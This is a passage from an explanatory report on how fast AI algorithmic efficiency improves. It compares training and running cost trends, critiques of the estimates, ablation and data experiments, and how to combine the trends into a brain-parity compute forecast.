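The result is a factor of 2 to 5 a year. This implies that an older kind of GPT would have needed about 40 to 4,000 times as much compute to get the same score. A ratio of 400, for instance, gives 3.2 a year. The wide range in step 2 has a limited effect on the yearly factor because the models are so far apart in time. Changing the ratio by a factor of ten changes the yearly factor by a factor of only about 1.6.

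The same arithmetic fails badly when the models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold difference came from one month of progress, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, per year. More likely, the two companies had different software all along.

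### Why the estimates disagree

These studies can only use models with a release date, a score and a known amount of training compute. Companies often keep training compute secret, so many important models are missing and the trends depend on the few that remain. The slope in the 2025 study comes from three LLaMA families with only 12 models in total. At one of Scher's capability levels, the fitted line shows the required training compute falling 30,000-fold a year, which nobody takes as a real rate of progress.

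Efficiency also grows at different speeds on different benchmarks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. In that time, methods common to the whole field made models 7.5 times more efficient on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 11 times more efficient on difficult mathematics problems, perhaps because developers put more effort into mathematics.

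Developers may also train models to do well on tests without making them much better at real work, which would make efficiency appear to grow faster than it does. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks that leading companies report with benchmarks that they don't. Models looked slightly more capable on the reported benchmarks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

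Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Studies usually count only the smaller model's compute, so the benefit of the larger model's training looks like a gain in efficiency. The main 2025 estimate of 6 times a year leaves out models known to be distilled, and including them lowers it to 5. That suggests distillation doesn't explain most of the result, but companies often don't reveal whether they used it, so both datasets probably include some undisclosed distilled models.

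Post-training, the stages of training that follow pretraining, causes a similar problem. The 2024 study leaves it out. Later studies include some of its benefits, since it raises benchmark scores, but public data on its compute are too sparse to measure a trend. Reasoning models add a further complication because they use more compute for each answer. A study that counts only training compute records the improvement as better software, even when some of it comes from using more compute to run the model.

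Finally, the simple formula assumes that every laboratory has equally good software in any given year. Mertens and colleagues tested this by giving each major developer its own efficiency level. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about 2.3 times. Among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The 60-fold and 41-fold gaps are both larger than the 7.5-fold gain that the whole field made over the period. A trend can therefore look fast or slow depending on which developers' models come first and last.

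### Whitfill's objection

If differences between laboratories were unrelated to how much compute each laboratory used, they would only add noise. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they are probably related, because a company tests its methods on small models before deciding how big a model to train.

The bias can go in either direction. If the companies with the best software also train on the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the formula includes only the data, so the benefit of better software is counted as a benefit of more data. The result overestimates the value of scaling and underestimates algorithmic progress. If instead a company with better software can lead the market with a modest model, while its rivals make up for worse software with more data, scaling looks less useful than it is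 and algorithmic progress looks faster than it is.

Whitfill's evidence for the second case comes from b, the exponent for data in the 2024 formula. Ho and colleagues estimated b at about 0.04, but experiments that varied the amount of data while keeping the algorithms fixed gave about 0.37, nine times as high. The yearly growth in data efficiency is another fitted number divided by b, so if the estimate of b were too low by a factor of nine, the growth rate would be too high by the same factor.

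If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would increase from 8.4 months to more than six years. Efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.12 a year instead of 2.7. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first pass and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its dataset.

Whitfill also ran simulations with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, setting the true growth in data efficiency at 45% a year. The method's estimate was only 16.5% when the correlation between software quality and amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed that laboratories differ.

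A true rate as low as 12% a year is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Hernandez and Brown compared designs at the same accuracy, so they didn't need to estimate an exponent, and they still found growth of 1.7 times a year in image recognition. The 2025 study measured its slope within families that share the same software, which removes much of the bias that Whitfill describes, and growth in the three families was 4, 5 and 20 times a year. But that study compares different companies' models over time, so the objection still partly applies.

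Whitfill would prefer to solve this by running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. Another option is to find something that changed how much compute companies used without affecting their software. Anson Ho has largely accepted the criticism, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. In *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for better evidence on whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development.

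### First arrivals and cheaper copies

Most of these measurements start when a model first reaches a capability and then track how much compute later models need to match it. Scher calls this catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the compute that better algorithms save when a model reaches a capability for the first time. It's much harder to measure, because it depends on how much compute the old methods would have needed, and usually nobody has tried to reach the capability with them.

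Hernandez and Brown recognized this limit in their own result. The 44-fold gain starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods. They suggested that scaling up DQN, an earlier game-playing program, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo used, or more. A fixed-level measurement that began with AlphaGo would miss that gain. They therefore thought the 44-fold figure might greatly understate progress in image recognition.

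Later developers, however, have advantages in catching up. They know that the goal is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the first model's outputs. If the first model used far more compute than necessary, matching it with less will look like great progress, even if the methods already existed when that model came out.

Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the least compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, fell by a factor of 50 after January 2023. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of almost 8,000. By contrast, they found that more compute alone could account for the entire rise in the best score, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. This last finding relies on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not published.

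The appropriate rate therefore depends on the machine. A new capability is likely to appear first in the largest data centre, so the frontier rate applies there. A 1,000-dollar computer would probably get the capability later, through a copy that needs less compute. A catch-up rate may then apply for a while, but only once the original exists. It can't continue for long, because three years at 60 times a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 200,000.

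For a general projection, a reasonable range is a factor of 2 to 10 a year, or 0.3 to 1.0 OOM. A factor of 3 is a moderate central value, close to the 2024 estimate and within the range from GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Forecasters who give weight to Whitfill's objection should add a case with slower growth, while those who expect large gains from post-training have reason to use the upper half of the range. The datasets all end in 2025 or earlier, so they also exclude the faster fall in pretraining loss during 2026.

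A 1,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency takes three years at the highest growth rate in the range and ten at the lowest. The same gain in hardware price-performance takes 17 to 26 years.

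## What the efficiency gains consist of

A forecaster has to know what produced a trend in algorithmic efficiency before extending it, because the possible causes have different limits. New inventions can continue even if training runs stay the same size. Some methods save more compute in larger runs, so their gains grow only if runs get larger. Gains from better data depend on finding or making more good text, and software that keeps chips busier stops helping once they are fully busy.

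The known inventions look far too modest to explain the size of the trend. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that language-model training had become about 22,000 times more efficient by 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and has a broadly similar design. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, Anson Ho's best guess for the current rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2.

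### Replacing one part at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested the inventions directly with ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a small, modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. Nearly all current language models use the Transformer design, which was introduced in 2017. They swapped one component at a time for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

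| Modern component | What it replaced | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling a layer's inputs | Rescaling after the layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a nonlinear function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

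Multiplying these numbers would exaggerate the total. When the team restored four older components at once, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from the separate results. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would run worse in a modern car than in the original Model T. Old parts work better with other old parts, so replacing modern parts one at a time makes each look more valuable than it is.

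The team also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and was the leading kind of language model before 2017. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient in runs of about 10^15 FLOP. That figure covers all the changes the team tested, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer.

The estimates for changes that are hard to test in tiny models come from earlier research, which suggests gains of about 2 times from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 times from better datasets and 1.6 times from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured gain of 7.9 times, these give a total of about 76 times, which is 290 times too small to explain the trend.

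### Gains that grow with compute

The missing factor could come from scale-dependent innovations, which save more compute in larger training runs. Some loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. When the remaining loss is plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes, the results of each training method fall along a roughly straight line that slopes down. A method that shifts the line left without tilting it saves the same factor of compute at every scale, whereas one that makes the line steeper saves a growing factor, because the old and new lines move apart as compute increases.

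The team describes each line with the formula

L − 1.9 = K × C^(−s)

Here L is the loss, 1.9 is the unavoidable part, C is training compute, K sets the height of the line and s sets its steepness. Choosing the same loss on both lines gives the efficiency gain:

C_old / C_new = constant × C_new^(s_new / s_old − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale.

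To measure the slopes, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million on the same web text. They found s = 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. These slopes give an exponent of about 0.39 in the formula, so ten times as much compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. The advantage grows from 7.9 times at 10^15 FLOP to about 29 times at 3 × 10^16. A Transformer with the four older components had a slope of 0.089, close to the modern one, so those components reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale.

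The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data. An influential 2020 rule, named after Jared Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with their Chinchilla model that parameters and data should grow at about the same pace. According to the team's formula, the correction raised efficiency by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a large training run in 2023.

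At that scale, the changes combine as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The total corresponds to growth of about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, but it is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, better tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the slopes could explain the difference.

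If this account is right, developers of small models have gained far less from algorithms than developers of large ones. The team estimates that training runs of 10^16 FLOP became only about 20 times more efficient, while hardware would improve about 32-fold in ten years under Moore's law. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison with figures from the first version of the study. By those figures, the total gain was 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did historically, but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to the Transformer.

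A trend can therefore continue for years after the invention that caused it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a world that switches to Transformers in 2018 and then only makes them bigger. If the Transformers' advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold by 2025, a comparison with LSTMs will show tenfold algorithmic progress since 2018, although nobody has improved the algorithm in that time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at 2 times.

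One reply to Byrnes is that the 2024 study may not make this mistake. The study's data include many models from after 2018 that differ in both release date and compute, so a statistical fit could in principle separate the effects of the two. If newer models did no better than older ones with the same compute, the fit would show no progress. In practice, the separation is unreliable because compute and release date rise so closely together.

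### How far the extrapolation reaches

The largest LSTM in the experiments used about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, while the headline result applies to runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, five orders of magnitude larger. Epoch AI objected to such a long extrapolation in the first version of the study, which went as far as 10^23 FLOP, and noted that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. The fitted lines imply that an LSTM would need more than 10^25 FLOP to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22, which is about eight orders of magnitude beyond that largest LSTM run.

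Small errors in the slopes grow when extrapolated this far. When the team changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, keeping the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. A less careful version of this test, which also alters the results at small scales, gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million times. The estimate has also changed between versions. The abstract for a 2026 conference put the gain at 6,930 times, about twice the figure in the November 2026 revision.

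The LSTMs may also not have been trained as well as they could be. Researchers spent years learning how to train Transformers at different sizes, and few have done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM's line steeper and narrow the gap. The Transformer's slope is more certain because it agrees with another group's careful measurements, which range from 0.092 to 0.106.

The study may also understate how much the gains depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts as a fixed gain of 2 times, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the gain kept growing with compute. One found a gain of 7 times at 10^22 FLOP, and the other found 20 times at 10^20. Because their estimates differ widely, the studies are better evidence that the gain grows with compute than of its exact size.

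The evidence that Transformers improve relative to LSTMs as scale increases is good, but the factor of 3,360 is a rough guess. The yearly rate is less sensitive to error in the total. A total gain of 485 times would mean growth of 1.75 times a year, and a total of 35,860 times would mean 2.6 times a year.

Scale-dependent methods are also hard to recognise early, since a small experiment may show little benefit. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and confirm. Small experiments can also overstate a method's benefit. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

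### Better data

The LSTMs and Transformers learned from the same text, so the experiments could not measure any benefit from improved data. An experiment published in September 2026 varied both the model recipe and the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one published recipe, including the model's design and training settings, and one public text dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a program to select the most useful pages from a much larger crawl of the web.

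The researchers trained models with different combinations of old and new recipes and data, using compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and switching from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much. These gains average 1.51 and 1.24 times per year, respectively.

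The separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 times multiply to 44, but changing the recipe and the dataset together gave a gain of only 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. As with the ablations, improvements measured separately seem to overlap when combined. The researchers describe the two effects as mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Both results can be true, because effects that add in benchmark points don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute.

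The budget is the main limit on what can be learned about large models from the experiment. Its largest run used about a thousandth of the compute of the 2023 run in the previous calculation, too little to show the benefit of most Transformer-era methods that help at scale. Several of those methods keep large training runs stable or fit long texts into memory, which doesn't help a small run. Careful data selection probably matters more for small models, which have little room for useless text. Forethought cites research in which filtering data helped small runs but hurt large ones, and with enough compute, no filtering worked best.

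The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, scored lower than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks measure general knowledge expressed in ordinary web prose. The experiment didn't include data that companies buy from human experts or generate with other models.

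Those omitted kinds of data are central to an earlier argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, which Epoch AI calls the best case for data as the main source of progress. Millidge points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They also spend a great deal on this data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Epoch AI adds the example of DistilBERT, a distilled model that kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

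The 2024 study measured only how well models predict text, and practice with exam questions does little to improve that, so data gains of the kind Millidge describes are a poor explanation of the 22,000-fold trend. They better explain the faster estimates from 2025, which are based on benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI, training compute grew little in 2025, so scale-dependent methods would not have helped much that year. Data gains could also help explain why models kept improving anyway.

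### What counts as efficiency

Byrnes sorts the changes in language models since 2018 into five groups and argues that only some of them belong in an efficiency trend:

1. Improvements to the core learning algorithm. Apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that these total less than 10 times, or about 30% a year. His rough sum is 3 times for mixture-of-experts, 1.5 for the other components in the ablations and 2 for everything the study left out.
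2. Methods that let a model handle long texts without running out of memory. He considers these very important but can't put a number on them.
3. Optimisations for particular hardware, such as better ways to split work among chips. These can give large gains over a careless first version but have a ceiling, because no chip can be more than 100% busy and no number can have less than one bit.
4. Better data.
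5. Changes that give models new abilities, such as training them to follow instructions, reason at length or use images.

The hardware optimisations are easy to count twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys many more chips and drops to 40% because they spend longer exchanging data. If its engineers get back to 60%, the new system runs 1.5 times faster, but a forecast that counts all the new chips at 60% of peak already includes that gain. The same applies when engineers make a model work with 4-bit numbers, if the hardware trend already uses 4-bit speeds.

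Records of chip use support this point. A reply to Byrnes lists published figures for large language models from 2019 to 2025, all between 30% and 55% of peak. Engineers have done a great deal of work to keep that share steady as the number of chips rose from one to tens of thousands.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that algorithmic progress was multiplying efficiency by about 4 each year in 2025. Byrnes suspects that this much-quoted figure involves double counting. At that rate, efficiency would grow 16,000-fold in seven years, which Byrnes finds unbelievable. In another reply, someone points out that Amodei was describing the current rate and may think progress used to be slower. Byrnes accepts that reading but doubts that progress has sped up much, because easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020.

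The most detailed objection was to the low figure for core algorithms. One critic lists more than a dozen methods in recent Chinese models that the ablation study did not test, including Muon, a replacement for AdamW that the critic credits with about a twofold gain. A co-author replied that the study covers only 2012 to mid-2023 and that most of these methods came later. This answers the criticism of the study, but Byrnes's total for the years since then remains little more than a guess.

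The same critic compares three families of models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. The published description of Gopher's algorithm doesn't obviously explain this, so the critic suggests that DeepMind had better methods. Byrnes thinks the data are at least as likely an explanation, since Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison can't separate the two explanations because the families differ in both methods and data.

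Readers also disagreed with Byrnes about the last group. One argued that reasoning training is an efficiency gain because a small model with it can match a much larger model without it. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain in early reasoning models was equivalent to using about 10 times more pretraining compute. But reasoning models use more compute for each answer, which a brain-parity projection should count as a loss of efficiency.

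The cost of running a model of fixed quality has nevertheless fallen about threefold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, according to a separate study that Byrnes accepts. He attributes most of this to distillation. One critic objected that inventing distillation should improve small models only once. Byrnes replied that the large models they learn from keep getting better, so distilling a newer one can give the same quality in a smaller model. If he is right, small models improve mainly because large ones do, and running costs would eventually stop falling if frontier models stopped improving.

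### Gains at a fixed small scale

GPT-2 offers a long comparison at a single level of performance. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that OpenAI spent about 43,000 dollars to train it in 2019. Karpathy's own small project, nanochat, beat its score on a set of 22 tests for about 73 dollars. That is a fall of about 600 times in seven years. Byrnes suggests how the factors might multiply:

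6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (core algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisations) × 8 (data) = 600

Excluding hardware improvements, the gain is a factor of 100, or 1.9 per year. Only the total comes from a measurement. Byrnes chose the other factors to show that his account is possible. A commenter doubted that optimisations could have contributed as much as a factor of 10, partly because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on Google's TPU chips, which are easier to run near full capacity than GPUs.

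A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun removes most of this guesswork. Contestants race to train a copy of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. They all use eight H100s, so neither hardware nor data can explain an improvement. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the 77 records that 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

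Much of this apparently very fast progress was catching up with existing work. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to existing ideas they adapted, and 1.6 to ideas that began in the contest. Muon was the only idea invented in the contest that was used in the first 20 records, and only one of those records used it. Relatively simple changes mattered a lot. For example, switching to a new software library for attention made training 30% faster.

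Progress was also uneven. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the speedrun record stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counts five contributions from AI agents by August 2026 and finds they make up a fairly small share of the total gain.

A longer baseline gives a better estimate of the yearly rate. METR cites separate analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach that start from the original GPT-2 in 2019. In both, the FLOP needed fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 times over seven years. Whitfill puts the total increase in speed on fixed hardware at 707 times, so by his figures the remaining factor of about 17 to 26 came from faster operations, for instance through 16-bit numbers and less movement of data in memory. A projection that already uses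 the hardware's 16-bit speed and assumes a realistic share of the peak should leave that factor out.

The rate of 1.6 to 1.7 times a year is well below the almost 3 times a year in the 2024 study. A lower rate would be expected for such small models if efficiency gains depend on scale, but the contest also holds the data fixed, which removes another possible source of progress. Muon also helped outside the speedrun, and the developers of the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 adopted it. Not every winning technique transfers, however, and METR expects those that suit only small models not to.

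The latest record holder trains 31 times as fast as the first but takes about as many FLOP per token to run, because the model's size barely changes.

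## Combining the trends and calculating a parity date

Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, because a faster chip speeds up an efficient program as much as a wasteful one. Hernandez and Brown made this point in 2020 and argued that a good model of AI progress should include both. Spending multiplies too, since twice the money buys roughly twice as many chips. The estimate by Genewein and colleagues that effective compute grows 11.25-fold a year combines all three:

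| Factor | Growth per year | OOM per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, per dollar | 1.5 | 0.18 | 17% |
| Investment | 2.5 | 0.40 | 38% |
| Algorithms | 3 | 0.48 | 45% |
| Product | 11.25 | 1.05 | 100% |

They round the product down to 10, or one OOM a year, as a conservative estimate. Over ten years the rounding lowers the total by a factor of three, but the uncertainty about algorithms matters more. Replacing their algorithmic factor of 3 with 2 or 10, the ends of the range suggested earlier, changes the product to 7.5 or 37.5 times a year.

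This growth rate applies to an industry that invests more every year. A person with a fixed budget benefits only from better hardware and algorithms, which together multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, or 0.65 OOM, so any wait is about 60% longer. Genewein and colleagues use a rate of 4 for this case and calculate that a workload costing $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

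### Counting the same improvement twice

Some published growth rates already include others. Epoch AI's rate for training compute, 5 times a year, includes the benefit of better chips. Multiplying it by 3 for algorithms gives 15 times a year. A forecaster who also multiplies by 1.49 for price-performance counts the better chips twice and gets 22 times a year, an error that grows to a factor of seven after five years.

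The number 2.5 is especially easy to misuse because three sources use it to mean different things. Genewein and colleagues use it for growth in investment. Epoch AI's dashboard uses it for growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use it for growth in the computing power available to run models. Only the investment figure can be multiplied by a hardware trend, because the other two already include improvements in chips.

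Price trends cause a similar problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems the world could run at a fixed level of ability grows 25-fold a year, from a tenfold gain in efficiency and a 2.5-fold increase in computing power. They base the tenfold gain on prices. GPT-3.5 cost 20 dollars per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later Llama 3.1 8B, which has a better MMLU score, cost about 4 cents. But part of that fall came from cheaper chips, which they estimate contributed a factor of 1.35 a year, and the 2.5-fold increase already includes that improvement. Removing it from the price trend leaves a 7.4-fold gain in efficiency, so the number of AI systems would grow about 18-fold a year instead of 25-fold. Lower profit margins probably explain some of the fall as well, since only OpenAI could set the price of GPT-3.5, while any company can offer Llama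 3.1 8B.

### When one factor depends on another

Multiplication also assumes that each factor would stay the same if another changed. This isn't entirely true of algorithmic efficiency, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. So a forecaster who wants to know what happens if investment stops growing can't just remove the 2.5 for investment and keep the 3 for algorithmic efficiency.

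By Forethought's rough estimates, efficiency doubled about every 7 months (a factor of 3.3 a year) while training compute grew at its historical rate, but only about every 13 months (a factor of 1.9 a year) with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. With hardware improving by a factor of 1.5 a year, the combined growth factor would fall from 4.9 to 2.9 a year if training runs stopped growing. The actual slowdown would be somewhat smaller, since better chips would still allow larger runs on the same budget.

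This dependence affects even the owner of a 1,000-dollar computer, because large companies train the models the owner runs, and the software gains depend partly on those companies continuing to spend more. A forecaster who draws inputs at random to get a range of dates should therefore pair slow growth in spending with slow growth in efficiency, instead of drawing the two independently.

### From training efficiency to running efficiency

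A parity date concerns the compute needed to run a system, while most estimates of algorithmic progress concern training. The earlier rules of thumb, 6ND FLOP for training and 2N per token for running, show how the two can differ. Suppose better algorithms allow a developer to reach the same performance with half the parameters and half the data. Training then takes a quarter of the compute, but running the model takes half. In general, if parameters and data shrink together,

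running gain = √(training gain)

A training gain of 3 times a year would then make models only 1.7 times cheaper to run.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give this argument in a footnote, but their main text treats the two gains as roughly equal. The footnote also cites a study of a simple board game, in which ten times more training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute grows tenfold a year. By the square-root rule, the compute needed to run a fixed level of ability would then fall by a factor of 3.2 each year, rather than the factor of about ten implied by treating the gains as equal.

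Developers can cut running compute by more than the square-root rule predicts if they train a small model on far more data than usual or distill a large model into a small one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that cutting running compute by one OOM this way takes one to two OOM of extra training compute. The owner of the machine that runs the model still benefits, but someone has to pay for the extra training.

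A more direct approach is to measure what it costs to run models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, did this in four steps:

1. They collected the lowest price per token for each model from archived web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025.
2. They multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on a benchmark. A model that reasons at length therefore counts as expensive even if each token is cheap.
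3. They removed any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price.
4. They fitted a trend to the price of a constant score.

The price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 a year on a competition-style mathematics test. The estimate for a software engineering test was 4.7, but it is based on only 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32.

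To separate the software gain from everything else that lowers prices, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. On GPQA Diamond, prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 for cheaper hardware leaves 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. The full price trend then splits into

1.43 (hardware) × 3.22 (algorithms) × 1.15 (competition) = 5.3

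On the mathematics test, the same method gives nearly the same algorithmic factor, 3.28, but a much larger competition factor, about 2.5. The choice of hardware trend matters little here. Epoch AI's newer price-performance figure of 1.49 would give an algorithmic factor of 3.1 on GPQA Diamond.

The choice of models matters much more. When the team included every open-weight model, not just the best-value ones, the hardware-adjusted price on GPQA Diamond did not fall at all. A factor of 3 therefore applies to someone who always switches to the best-value model, which is a fair assumption for a forecast of what a machine could do. The fall also varied with performance: for all models together, it was 31-fold a year among the highest scorers on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold among the lowest. Some of the gain may come from keeping chips busier, which lowers the price of an answer without reducing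 its FLOP.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, written with Emberson for Epoch AI, finds a faster fall in prices. The lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe this as six times faster than the fall in the price of compute. That fits the trend for chips if "six times" compares rates in OOM a year, since 13-fold is 1.11 OOM and a sixth of that is 0.19.

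The price in the study's best-known example fell much faster than average. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cost about $0.30 per question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, and that GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 in mid-2026. Tabarrok puts the decline at 725-fold in under 18 months, which is at least 80-fold a year, or six times the average yearly factor.

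Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower estimate: they counted how many tokens each model used, left out the technology's first years, and had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Tadepalli combines four estimates into one rate of improvement in running efficiency. He gives half the weight to the 3.22 from open-weight prices, which he considers the only one that measures the right thing. He divides the rest equally among three training estimates: 2.7 a year for language models, 2.5 for image classifiers, and 1.09 for the part of language-model progress that does not depend on scale. The result is a factor of 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

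| Trend | Factor per year | OOM per year | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | 9 to 900 | 0.95 to 2.95 | Software, hardware, competition |
| Roodman, price of a fixed score | 13 | 1.11 | Software, hardware, competition |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price of a fixed score | 5.3 to 11.7 | 0.72 to 1.07 | Software, hardware, competition |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3.2 to 3.3 | 0.51 to 0.52 | Mostly software |
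| Tadepalli, combined estimate | 2.5 (1.5 to 7.5) | 0.40 | Software |

Only the last two rows belong in a projection that also multiplies by hardware growth. They make 3 a reasonable central annual factor for both running and training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also points out that estimates of running and training efficiency agree closely, with halving times of 6 to 8 months. But the square-root rule explains only a 1.7-fold gain a year in running efficiency. The rest may come largely from distillation, long training of small models and better ways of serving them, so the agreement doesn't show that running efficiency will always follow training efficiency.

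These trends apply to a fixed level of ability. The cost of running the best available models has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year on the benchmarks Gundlach and colleagues studied, because the models are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast when the team held the cost of running the test constant. The first system to match the brain at some task may therefore need far more computing power than these trends suggest.

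### The reference problem

A machine with 10^16 effective FLOP/s, relative to 2025 software, can do what a machine with 10^16 raw FLOP/s could do running that software. It matches the brain only if 2025 software used its operations as well as the brain does.

To include this in the calculation, let b be the number of FLOP the reference algorithm needs to do the work of one FLOP in the brain estimate. The target in effective FLOP/s is then b times the brain estimate, and the crossing date moves by

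log10(b) / (h + a) years

where h and a are again the growth of hardware and algorithmic efficiency in OOM per year. At a combined 0.65 OOM a year, a reference algorithm 100 times as wasteful as the brain delays the date by about three years. One that is 100 times as efficient brings it forward by the same amount.

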